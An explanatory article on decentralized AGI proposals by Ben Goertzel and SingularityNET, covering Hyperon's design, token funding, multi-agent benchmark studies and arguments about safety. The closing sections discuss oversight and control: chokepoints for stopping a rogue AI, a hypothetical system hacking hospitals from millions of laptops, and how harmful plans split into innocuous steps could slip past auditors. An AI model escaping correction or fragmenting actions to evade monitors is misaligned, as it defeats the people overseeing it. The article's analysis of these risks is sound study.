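# Decentralized networks of AI agents and humans as a proposed path to beneficial AGI

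## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Decentralized AGI is a proposal for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Its supporters want AGI to come from an open network of many AI programs and people, with no single owner, instead of from a model that one company trains, owns and sells access to. They expect such a network to behave better because it would learn its values from the people who take part in it. The best-known supporter is Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher who heads SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services, and co-founded OpenCog Hyperon, a software framework for building AGI. Most of the writing in favor of the idea comes from him and his colleagues, who have decades of work and a good deal of money at stake.

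### The basic terms

An agent is a program that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and exchanging messages with people or other programs. A decentralized network connects agents, people and machines under shared rules, and no single owner can control or stop it.

A blockchain is one way to keep shared rules among strangers. Many computers each hold a copy of a record, for example of payments or votes, and change it only when enough of them agree, so the owner of one machine cannot quietly alter past entries. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out its terms automatically, such as releasing a payment once a job is complete. A token is a unit that the blockchain tracks. People can pay with it, trade it for ordinary money on an exchange and, in many projects, vote with it.

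SingularityNET works roughly as follows. A developer writes an AI service, such as one that translates text, and puts it online as an agent. Anyone with the network's development kit can do this, according to the documentation of NuNet, a sister project. A customer calls the service and pays in tokens. The customer may also be an agent, as the original white paper, quoted in Bitcoin Magazine, describes agents that "exchange work and subcontract".

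Goertzel's definition of general intelligence is looser than the one above. According to Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) in *OpenCog Hyperon*, he defined it in the early 1990s as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He later came to think that an intelligent system may pick up and drop goals, and that AGI does not need a precise definition. That makes it harder to tell when a network would have succeeded, which is a reason to keep the plainer definition.

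### What the proposal is set against

Most of today's strongest AI systems come from centralized training. One organization gathers a very large body of text and other data, uses hardware it controls to train a neural network to predict that data, and decides who may use the result. The raw model is capable but will help with nearly anything, so the organization trains it further, in a stage called ethical fine-tuning. People rate the model's answers, or another model rates them against written principles, and the training shifts the model toward answers that score well. Fine-tuning adjusts the same numbers (the model's weights) that hold its abilities, and anyone with a copy of the weights can adjust them again.

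Goertzel objects both to corporate ownership of AI and to relying on fine-tuning for safety. In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2019) complained of an oligopoly of large corporations that look after their own stakeholders. In a 2026 blog post, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel pointed out that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its defensive habits. He wants an AGI whose good behavior comes from its structure and does not depend on "after-the-fact safety patches", as he put it in the abstract for his talk *The Path to Robust deAGI*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

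AI companies can also learn from many participants, because they collect ratings from ordinary users after release and can use them in later training. The remaining difference between these companies and a decentralized network is who decides which feedback counts.

### Two claims in one proposal

The proposal makes a claim about capability and a claim about ethics. The capability claim is that general intelligence will arise from interaction among many agents and people. In *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018) write that one approach to AGI is through "complex structures and dynamic properties arising from decentralized networks" of AI agents. Patchwork AGI is a name for general ability that a group has but no single member does.

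Proponents claim that the network will learn to behave ethically from taking part in human life and from its participants' collective feedback. Goertzel and his Hyperon co-authors described teaching values as a process, not something to achieve "rigidly once and for all". They found it intuitive that early systems used in healthcare, education, science and art will become more compassionate toward people, but they cited no experiment to support this. Montes and Goertzel combined the claim about ethics with one about capability, predicting that coordination between AIs will help them evolve into an AGI "that is both highly capable and beneficial".

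Either claim could be true without the other. If only the capability claim is true, a marketplace of agents could grow very capable because customers pay for results, and end up serving whoever pays most, including fraudsters. If only the ethics claim is true, the network might never get beyond selling narrow services, but learning from participants could still be a good way to teach ethics, and a company could use the method for a model in its own data center. So a demonstration that twenty agents solve a problem better than one is evidence about their capability, not about how they would treat the people involved.

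Hyperon's builders do not need the capability claim to be true. Hyperon is closer to a design for one mind than for many, and Goertzel and colleagues wrote that it "can operate perfectly well" without any of the blockchain tools. Without them, it would run on ordinary server farms behind firewalls, and it would be hard to run one system whose parts belong to different owners. If such a system reached human-level ability on a single company's servers, Goertzel would have his AGI, but this would not show whether general intelligence can emerge from a decentralized network.

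### Open code, many machines, shared control

People often use "decentralized" to cover three more things together, though they can occur separately. Open-source code is code that anyone may read, copy and change. Decentralized computing spreads the work over many machines in many places. Decentralized control means that no single party can decide what the system does, alter it or switch it off. A company can run one model in data centers on three continents and still control every copy, and a hobbyist can publish code that runs on only one laptop.

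Hyperon's code is open, but Goertzel and colleagues admitted in 2023 that a small group around SingularityNET and the company TrueAGI had done most of the work, in "a somewhat insular manner". Goertzel also said that the older OpenCog project had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers. Hyperon's first trial of a distributed knowledge store held 300 million entries on a cluster of five servers. The computing was distributed, but nothing about the trial suggests that control was.

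Control of the network is the least proven part of the proposal. The blockchain project directory Built on Cardano describes an early arrangement in which the SingularityNET Foundation oversees the network and runs it day to day, while token holders make most of the major decisions. NuNet's documentation describes democratic governance as an aim for when the network has "matured". Token holders are also not the same group as participants, since someone can buy tokens without using the network. Many people whom AGI would affect will never own a token.

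Goertzel does not think openness is enough. In his 2026 post, he wants Hyperon, running on a blockchain, to do better than "an uncoordinated free-for-all of black-box open weights", meaning models that anyone can download and run however they like. In the same post, he denies that decentralization is automatically safe. He thinks it prevents some failures and makes others possible.

### From Webmind to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

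The idea is older than blockchain. In a debate published by Shapira as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel recalled thinking, in the early days of the web, that an AI should have nodes on machines all over the world, coordinating "with no central owner or controller". He tried to build something like this at his first AI company, Webmind. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) dates the Webmind system to 1997–2001 and its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, to 2001–2008.

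The change from Webmind to Novamente matters for the capability claim because, for engineering reasons, the project spent years moving away from a decentralized design. Webmind was a population of agents, each carrying out its own functions. By Goertzel's account, the technology of the time could not support practical AGI in that form. Novamente instead used a set of thinking processes that worked on one shared store of knowledge, which suited ordinary computers better. Hyperon's developers intend it to support either design.

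In 2008 the Novamente team released large parts of its code as OpenCog, an open-source project. SingularityNET was founded in 2017 by organizations including the OpenCog Foundation, the blockchain software firm Vulpem, and Hanson Robotics, which built the humanoid robot Sophia. Its stated purpose was ethical as well as commercial, and its second white paper (SingularityNET, 2019) set the goal of technology that is "benevolent by human standards" and a network that rewards beneficial players. Montes and Goertzel's article, published the same year in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, used SingularityNET as its case study, so Goertzel was assessing his own project.

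Around 2020, a group of OpenCog developers decided the software was too slow and too hard to use, and began to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon. Their October 2023 paper is the fullest public description of the design. In it, they acknowledged that their early versions lacked many aspects of the general intelligence of a one-year-old child, but thought it plausible that human-level AGI could arrive within three to ten years.

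SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in 2024 with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. Holders of the three projects' tokens began converting them into one common token at fixed ratios, according to *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?*, a guide on the token-trading site DEXTools. The alliance has since had disputed votes and withdrawals. Goertzel and his collaborators are also building ASI:Chain, a blockchain for running Hyperon across machines with different owners, and OmegaClaw, a family of agents that combine Hyperon components with existing language models.

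People outside this circle have proposed related systems for more modest reasons. *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2019), a conference paper on Microsoft's research site, describes a system in which participants build a dataset together and smart contracts host a continuously updated model. The van der Schaar Lab, a machine-learning research group, envisions one open network where agents with different owners negotiate and trade services, alongside any private networks that survive. The lab lists interoperability, efficiency and economic exchange as the benefits. Someone could want such a network as useful infrastructure without expecting it to produce general intelligence or good values.

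### Who pays, and who gains

OpenCog's earlier backers included the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Hanson Robotics and a foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. SingularityNET's main new source of money was a token sale, which was 400 percent oversubscribed, according to VentureBeat.

HackerNoon gave this breakdown of the original one billion tokens, whose trading symbol was, confusingly, AGI:

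| Recipient | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|
| Buyers in the token sales | 500 |
| Reward pool for agents in the network, over ten years | 200 |
| Founders | 180 |
| SingularityNET Foundation | 80 |
| Campaign bounties | 45 |

The figures add up to 1,005 million, so at least one of them is slightly wrong. The founders and the Foundation together held about a quarter of the tokens. HackerNoon reported a price of around 20 cents after trading began in January 2018, which made the founders' share worth about $36 million on paper.

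Companies provide, or hope to provide, a second source of funding. TrueAGI aims to sell Hyperon-based systems to businesses, Zarqa to improve language models with Hyperon, and Rejuve Biotech to use it in research on aging. Several of the Hyperon paper's authors work on these ventures, and they concede in the paper that a commercial company will "always at least have a mixed motivation" because it must also serve its owners.

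If the tokens rise in price, the gains go to founders, the Foundation, early buyers and any developers who kept the tokens they earned. The proposal is directly linked to the price because customers pay for services in tokens, and speculators would also have a reason to buy if many people believed that AGI would emerge from the network. Goertzel openly acknowledges his own stake, and employees of AI companies have a similar one because they own shares that rise with confidence in centralized training. These interests don't make the claims false, but they do mean that Goertzel's assurances cannot replace independent tests.

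### What "in step" could mean

A system's ethics can fall behind its abilities because new abilities create situations that its earlier training never covered. For example, an assistant that has learned not to deceive customers can easily apply that rule while it only drafts emails for a person to check. Once it negotiates contracts for weeks with hundreds of other agents, the same rule has to cover omissions, misleading hints and lies that a subcontractor tells on its behalf. Builders also tend to hear more about poor performance than about harm to third parties, because customers notice at once when a system cannot do the job, while the harm may take months to surface. A system able to rewrite its own software could also change its values.

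Ethics would keep up with ability on its own if intelligence brought compassion with it. In the debate that Shapira published, Goertzel said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even from a nasty start, but that he had tried to convince himself of this and had not "quite managed to yet". So even on his view, somebody has to keep ethics in step with ability, which can mean at least three things.

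It can mean that the system understands human values better as it grows more capable. This is the easiest version to believe. Goertzel and colleagues reported that, in their experiments, large language models outperformed most individuals at predicting what highly ethical people would do. Goertzel concluded that people mostly know what is right but put their own interests, or their group's, ahead of it. He added that the same models can produce plausible excuses for unethical acts. A system could understand people's values very well and still act against them, as a skilled con artist does.

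It can mean that the system holds its values more firmly, so that it acts on them even when doing so sets back its other goals, when someone tries to trick it, and after it has modified itself. Better understanding does not guarantee this, and greater ability may even make it less likely, since a more capable system can find better arguments for making an exception.

Or it can mean that people and other agents enforce the values more strongly, through ratings, payments, votes and audits, whatever the system's own goals are. Goertzel's abstract for a March 2026 talk at SCaLE, an open-source software conference, mentions "verification mechanisms that let communities audit and constrain AGI behavior" and blockchain votes on major upgrades. Enforcement can keep up with a more capable system only if the people and agents checking it can still understand what it is doing.

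How demanding each of these proposals is depends on how ethical AGI needs to be. In his 2026 post, Goertzel sets a low first standard, "acatastrophe", meaning that AGI never destroys or egregiously harms humanity. He regards full agreement with human values as almost surely unnecessary. Acatastrophe is a much easier target for a single system than sharing everything people care about. But it is harder than it looks for an open network, because every sufficiently powerful agent must meet the standard or be stopped by the rest of the network.

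Goertzel also wants the values to change. In 2021 he wrote that the ethics of AGI systems will take different forms as they mature, and that advanced systems, with suitable design and education, should reach a "reflective ethics" beyond what human brains allow. The Hyperon paper expresses a similar hope that its systems will develop values of their own, close to compassion, joy, growth and choice. This is in tension with holding values firmly. If a mature system comes to disagree with the people who taught it, they will need a way to tell whether its ethics have improved or merely drifted.

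## How could general intelligence arise from many agents?

One program can already call another for work it cannot do itself. Supporters of this approach expect that if enough programs of enough kinds call one another freely, the network as a whole will be able to do most of what people can do.

### One request, several agents

A group of agents can have an ability that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of four agents producing a financial analysis report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A splits up the request and gives the data gathering to Agent B, which can search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from the figures and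 the news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

A company that runs all four agents can give Agent A a fixed list of programs to call, but in an open market Agent A has to find them. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, that let agents discover and use one another's skills. SingularityNET planned a more elaborate system, called AI-DSL, for matching customers with services. Goertzel and colleagues described it in 2023, while it was still in development. AI-DSL would compare what each service takes in, what it produces and how others have rated it, then put together a sequence of services, favoring the fastest, the cheapest or the best depending on the customer's needs.

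Developers on SingularityNET earn tokens for each successful call. If "successful" only means that an answer came back, Agent A can easily pay for a wrong one. Suppose Agent C misreads one year's revenue, taking thousands for millions. Agent D's code then runs without error but shows sales growing a thousandfold. Only Agent A sees all the pieces, so it has to catch the mistake, perhaps by comparing the figure with Agent B's news stories or by paying another document reader to repeat the work. Both cost money, and checking some kinds of work takes as much skill as doing them.

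After delivering the report, Agent A rates the others. Agent C's reputation score drops, and the next agent that needs a document reader chooses a different one. The network now produces better financial reports because the work goes to different members, even though nobody has retrained any of them.

Much of the intelligence in this example comes from Agent A, which has to know what a good report contains, which skills it needs and which results look wrong. An agent that could do this for any subject, using the specialists as tools, would already be close to general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues think that a smarter orchestrator, an agent that plans and assigns the work as Agent A does, could suddenly make a whole network more capable. They also think general ability could emerge without an orchestrator, through agents that buy or borrow skills directly from each other. That would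 be better evidence for Goertzel's claim, since one very able member could not explain the result.

### Hyperon's components

Hyperon combines several kinds of reasoning in one system by having them all work on the same store of knowledge, the Atomspace. The Atomspace is a graph whose points represent things and ideas and whose links represent relations between them. Hyperon's developers call both points and links "Atoms". In a simple graph, such as a map of friendships, each link joins two points. Mindplex's *ELI5* (2025), a beginner's introduction in a magazine from the SingularityNET group, explains that an Atomspace link can join any number of points and can also connect to other links. A system can therefore store the statement that a company's revenue fell and attach to it a statement about who reported this and how reliable they are.

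Programs written in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, search and rewrite the Atomspace. They are also made of Atoms, so a program can inspect and change itself or other programs just as it does facts. In an example from Goertzel and colleagues, the Atomspace holds the facts `(Sam is a frog)`, `(Tom is a cat)` and `(Sophia is a robot)`. A query finds facts that match the pattern `($x is a robot)` and puts whatever fills the blank `$x` into `(I know $x the robot)`. Only one fact matches, so the query returns `(I know Sophia the robot)`. Developers build longer reasoning by chaining many such matches.

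Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw conclusions from uncertain facts. For example, if most retailers with falling sales cut their dividends, and one retailer's sales have probably fallen, PLN estimates how likely that retailer is to cut its dividend. According to Goertzel and colleagues, PLN's biggest challenge is choosing which inference to make next. A large Atomspace allows an enormous number of valid inferences, and almost none of them lead to a useful conclusion.

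MOSES evolves programs by generating many small candidates, scoring how well each does a job, and building new ones from the best. It can find patterns that nobody has written down, but it needs data and a clear scoring rule.

ECAN (Economic Attention Networks) determines which Atoms the other processes should concentrate on. Each Atom holds two artificial currencies, called short-term and long-term importance, and equations move currency toward Atoms that have been useful for the system's current goals. Atoms with enough short-term importance form the system's focus of attention. These currencies are numbers inside the program, unconnected to the tokens that customers spend.

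Developers can also attach large language models to Hyperon, but the design does not put them in charge.

### How one process rescues another

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) defines cognitive synergy as a relationship in which processes controlling the same system help each other when they get stuck. Suppose a Hyperon system has to estimate whether a retailer will miss its profit forecast. PLN starts from the stored facts, but it has thousands of possible next steps, and none of those it tries makes the answer much more certain. The system then gives MOSES the problem and ten years of retailers' accounts. MOSES evolves a short program that predicts past misses fairly well by checking whether unsold stock grew faster than sales for two quarters in a row. The system writes this rule into the Atomspace, and PLN applies it to the retailer and continues reasoning.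 ECAN raises the importance of facts about stock, so PLN spends less time on everything else.

PLN can also help MOSES by using earlier experience to guide the search when there are too many candidate programs to test.

Switching between processes only makes sense if it saves effort overall. Put simply, the condition is:

cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it elsewhere + cost of translating the answer back < cost of carrying on

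Goertzel expresses this condition in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. The formal model defines synergy but doesn't show how often real systems achieve it. He nevertheless suggests that any general intelligence running on feasible hardware needs different learning methods for different kinds of memory, and that these methods must help one another keep searches from growing out of control. The Hyperon paper includes tables of which processes should help which others and describes these synergies as suspected to be critical for advanced AGI, though several entries read "No significant direct synergy".

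### One mind on many machines, or many minds

PLN and MOSES can help each other when one gets stuck because they share an Atomspace. Goertzel wrote in his 2021 theory paper that the specialized algorithms must have access to each other's internal states to do this. The agents in the financial example exchange requests and results, and they might belong to different companies, which have good reasons to keep internal states secret. So even convincing evidence of cognitive synergy inside Hyperon would not show that unrelated agents in a market can achieve it.

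A system that runs on many machines can still be a single mind. Hyperon's distributed Atomspace spreads one store of knowledge over several computers and keeps the entries a program is using close to that program. André Senna, who led its design, found that the usual database methods for guessing which entries to keep close perform badly with the Atomspace. Good guesses would matter even more if the machines were on different continents, because fetching an entry after a wrong guess would take longer.

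Goertzel and colleagues alternate between locating intelligence in one system on the network and in the network as a whole. In one passage, Hyperon is "a very sophisticated and general AI service" offered on SingularityNET beside many smaller ones, which would make SingularityNET only a marketplace for Hyperon's intelligence. In another, every local Atomspace becomes a SingularityNET agent of its own, and they see potential for "significant amounts of emergent intelligence" at the level of the network.

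Alexey Potapov, who co-wrote the Hyperon paper, makes an argument that counts against the project's own marketplace, SingularityNET. He imagines a language model that plays chess by calling MuZero, a game-playing program. If the user asks it to checkmate with the rook, the language model can't pass the request on, because MuZero has no way to take such an instruction. If the user wants two games in which the same type of piece moves on both boards each turn, the language model would have to coordinate two copies of MuZero without understanding either position. Potapov concludes that an AGI needs a shared representation of the world. A SingularityNET customer who pays for one call at a time, to a program whose workings are hidden, is in much the same position as the language model. Agents that exchange ordinary sentences can pass on much more than MuZero could, which reduces the problem but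 doesn't remove it.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In their patchwork AGI hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues propose that general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents that each fall well short of it. They consider current AI patchy because it reasons expertly about some hard problems but makes embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. A network could fill these gaps by sending each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it. It could also get around limits such as how much text one model can take in at once.

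Tomašev and colleagues cite Montes and Goertzel's 2019 article as one precedent. Another is Comprehensive AI Services, a model Eric Drexler published the same year. In their summary, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from a single all-purpose agent. His model does not require the services to share a mind or a set of goals.

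The economic argument is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. This demand supports a growing number of specialist agents, along with software to direct work among them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents that people would mainly direct and check. How soon this could happen depends on the cost of connecting agents and putting them to work. The network would stay sparse if that cost were high, but common standards could make it dense very quickly.

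That is a good explanation of why many specialized agents might exist, but it doesn't show that together they would produce general intelligence. A network of cheap specialists still needs an agent or person to recognize an unfamiliar problem and work out who should handle it. The price advantage can also disappear. If a specialist saves 40 cents on a job, but finding it and checking its work costs 50 cents, the general model is cheaper.

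A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognize because it may not arrive at a single moment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general intelligence. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and act as "intelligence cores".

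Human participation makes it harder to test whether a network of agents is generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues admit that it arguably makes the idea of patchwork AGI trivial, since a network with enough people in it can already do anything people can do. They would still count a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if people did only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Goertzel's supporters want people to be much more involved, so anyone testing their capability claim would have to work out how much of the result came from the people.

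Tomašev and colleagues worry that a patchwork AGI could form without anyone recognizing it. To prepare for that danger, they propose controlled markets with several layers of safeguards. Goertzel wants a network mind and is trying to create the conditions for one. Both could be right that a network can become generally intelligent, and they would then disagree about whether it is safe to let such a mind develop in the open.

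### Comparing teams with single agents

A group can look more capable than its members because it has more computing power. Four language-model agents, for example, can process far more text than one. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore compares a team with the best single agent possible with the same total budget.

The paper also gives a limit on how many reports one agent can combine. An agent that can read *W* tokens at once can combine at most *W*/*m* reports of *m* tokens each, rounded down. For example, an agent with room for 100,000 tokens can combine 50 reports of 2,000 tokens each. The senders write 100,000 tokens and the receiver reads them, so communication alone uses 200,000. Halving the length of the reports would let the agent combine 100, but each would leave out more detail. A network with thousands of agents on one task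 would need layers of summaries, and each layer could leave out something important.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralized team, every agent debated with every other. A hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

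The table gives average success rates, with the relative change from a single agent in brackets.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
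| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19%) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. The large gain came in finance, on the same sort of work as in the DeepMind example. One agent could study regulatory news while another read filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps that depend on each other. The centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, but only the agent that made the object was doing necessary work.

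Decentralized teams had the highest average success rate, but their 47.7 percent was only slightly above the 46.6 percent for single agents, and they used 3.6 times as many turns of reasoning. "Decentralized" here meant only that the agents could all talk to each other. The researchers controlled all of them, and the agents didn't have to find unfamiliar partners, agree on prices or deal with fraud.

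The experiment also did not recreate the division of tools in the DeepMind example. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, so the single agent could search, read filings and calculate by itself. Teams still did much better in finance, which suggests that dividing the work can help even when one agent has all the tools. The patchwork hypothesis relies more on differences between agents, and there is little evidence that those differences help. In a small trial of 13 teams of mixed models, centralized teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model. Decentralized teams scored 2 points higher, and the researchers attributed most of that to the stronger model in the mix.

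Mistakes spread more when nobody checked them. Kim and colleagues estimated that, relative to a single agent, errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralized teams, 5.1 times in hybrid teams and 4.4 times in centralized teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on logs of what the agents did. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since those teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents failed on 53 percent. Amplification also had no clear separate effect on performance once the researchers accounted for cost and efficiency. Still, if a central checker gives the best protection, that is a problem for an open market, because a decentralized network would have to do without one or persuade its members to trust one.

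Larger teams needed many more turns to finish a task. A single agent needed about seven, and the fitted trend predicts about 157 for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues concluded that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows past three or four members. This limits how many agents should work closely on one task, but a marketplace could still have a million members if each task went to only a few.

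They also offered a rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time, and hurts above that. The rule predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 16 checks, each of which used only 20 tasks. But the statistical support for the 45 percent figure is weak. The figure depends partly on an estimated effect of team size that could easily be zero, and partly on an interaction between team size and single-agent success that was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The best-supported finding was that teams tend to succeed on tasks where single agents succeed, which doesn't help in deciding whether to use a team.

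Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. They compared a single agent with a team in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, using six models. Each team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent and a policy advisor, all running on the same model. The team could write up to four times as much text as the single agent needed for a typical long conversation, but its success rate was still 28 percentage points lower on average in the main analysis. In the two settings where the rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the text limit, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the usual cost.

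Bad design caused part of the 28-point loss. The orchestrator could not see the instructions for the database agent's tools, and when it ordered a change to records, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. A fix raised this to 72 percent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the whole experiment with it. The result also depended somewhat on the simulated customer, since switching to a different one produced a 10-point gain for the team in one airline setting. Well-designed teams would therefore probably lose less than 28 points. But the result is still quite relevant to an open market, where an orchestrator will often have an incomplete description of an unfamiliar agent's tools.

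*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. This held across three model families. The paper's explanation is that a message between agents can lose information about the original problem but cannot add any. A team can still do better if a single agent makes poor use of a long text, if the agents have access to different information, or if they can work in parallel on questions that don't depend on each other.

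Some studies that Yang and Shi review found that teams help less as models improve, and another found that small models below a certain level of ability fail to collaborate at all. These findings are a problem for the economic argument, because the cheapest specialists may be too weak to work together, while the strongest models gain less from doing so.

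## Why do supporters think a network would be safer than centralized training?

Supporters also say that a decentralized network would be safer than a company's model, regardless of which was more capable. Goertzel made the fullest recent case for this in his 2026 post on avoiding catastrophe. He was responding to two AI companies' published plans for recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, called for a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. According to Goertzel, OpenAI wanted the United States to stay in the lead and AI to become better at defense than at attack.

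Goertzel thinks each company focused on a single factor, speed or leadership, and ignored the conditions that determine whether it helps. He lists seven of these conditions, which he calls hinges, and argues that Hyperon running on ASI:Chain does better on them than the alternatives. He claims only that such a network is a better bet than a secretive company or a crowd of freely downloadable models, so a critic who shows that the network is dangerous must also show that something else is less dangerous.

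### Avoiding catastrophe without sharing every value

Goertzel complains that people use "alignment" for two different things. In what he calls the warm sense, an AI shares our goals and is on our side. In the cold sense, its goals may seem alien to us, but it never does anything horrible to us. He thinks nearly every serious argument about AI catastrophe depends only on the cold sense, which he calls acatastrophe.

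Goertzel argues that even shared values wouldn't be enough, because most people who have caused destruction on a huge scale were not psychopaths and held recognizably human values. He therefore objects to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to give superintelligence something like maternal instincts. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Goertzel complains that Hinton's response to this danger requires the most demanding kind of value agreement possible.

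Goertzel admits that avoiding catastrophe is a very low standard. An AGI could meet it and still put millions of people out of work in countries too poor to support them, and he asks who would pay a basic income in the Central African Republic. His next goal is abundance, with enough food, energy, health care and education for everyone. That would require an AI inclined to help people, though it could still have strange tastes and beliefs.

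Even the low bar of avoiding catastrophe requires some understanding of human values. Goertzel counts ruining people's lives as a catastrophe, along with killing, enslaving and tormenting them. Suppose an AI plans to cover most of the world's farmland with solar panels and feed everyone from factories. To judge whether this would ruin farmers' lives or free them from hard work, it has to know what farmers care about, and it needs some reason to act on the answer. Goertzel would accept even the gradual replacement of humans by digital beings if people chose it freely over generations, so the AI would also have to tell free choice from pressure.

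Goertzel would rather rely on safeguards than on motherly love to keep AI safe. He wants people to be able to inspect the AI's thinking and audit how it rewrites itself, a group to oversee it, and nobody to be able to steal a useful copy. These safeguards would help people notice and correct a bad AI, but they don't explain why an AI that could escape correction would choose not to. In his debate with Shapira, Goertzel said that compassion should be one of the system's top-level goals. The two positions are compatible, but together they mean that the network's safety depends heavily on the character of the AIs inside it.

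### Would AGI need giant data centers?

If AGI needs a very expensive data center, governments can find the few places able to run it and monitor or limit them. Goertzel calls this a chokepoint and expects Hyperon to remove it. Most neural networks today learn by backpropagation, which measures the error in the final answer and passes corrections back through every layer. Machines sharing that work have to exchange a lot of data quickly, so companies put them close together. Goertzel favors predictive coding, in which each layer predicts its neighbor's activity and adjusts to reduce its own error. He argues that this could run on large networks of ordinary computers, and that Hyperon's logic and program evolution would be even easier to distribute.

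Nobody has shown that this works at the scale AGI would need. Goertzel told Shapira that academics had long explored alternatives to backpropagation without scaling them up, and that his own projects needed a lot more computing power. OmegaClaw, which he says turned out far more capable than he expected, still relies on language models that companies train in the giant data centers he hopes to make unnecessary. Even if ordinary computers were enough, a company with 100,000 advanced chips could download Hyperon's open code and probably run it faster than anyone else.

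A chokepoint can also make a harmful AI system easier to stop. Suppose a new system starts breaking into hospital computers. The authorities can cut the power to one building if the system needs a special data center, but if it runs on two million laptops in 90 countries, they need the help of many owners, some of whom won't know their laptops are involved.

Goertzel replies that nobody can keep AGI locked up, so the choice is between different kinds of widely distributed AGI. But he also writes that if Hyperon succeeds, AGI will stop depending on giant data centers. He would then be helping to create the situation he presents as unavoidable. His reply works only if someone else would probably end that dependence soon without him, and he gives little evidence for that.

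He also says that Anthropic's idea of a pause assumes that advanced training happens in large runs that outsiders can monitor. But Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment, which makes even detecting them harder than in earlier arms control. Both sides expect verification to be very difficult, and they disagree about whether to try. Cheap hardware would make verification much harder.

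### Reading the system's reasoning

People mostly have to judge a language model's goals from its behavior, because its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that mean little on their own. Hyperon would keep more of its knowledge in a readable form. An auditor could follow PLN's chains of inference, search the Atomspace, trace which ideas ECAN had prioritized, and read the programs that MOSES produces. Goertzel adds that the public could do this on ASI:Chain, but not in a company's closed lab.

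Some questions would be easier to answer about Hyperon than about a language model. For example, if Hyperon keeps all its goals in the Atomspace, a search could show in seconds whether any of them had changed in the past week, whereas nobody can search a language model's weights that way.

Checking everything is much harder. Suppose the system takes a million inference steps per second. A person who checks one step per second, eight hours a day, would need about 35 days to review one second of its activity. Software could do the checking, but then people would have to trust the software. Each step might also look harmless alone. For example, one process might rent a laboratory while another orders equipment and a third looks up how a virus spreads.

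Another problem is that neural networks inside the system supply premises that nobody can explain. Suppose PLN concludes that a borrower will probably default, partly because a language model assigned 83 percent confidence to the claim that he is lying. An auditor can see exactly how PLN used that figure but not why the language model produced it. The more a system relies on language models, as OmegaClaw does, the more of its clear reasoning starts from such premises.

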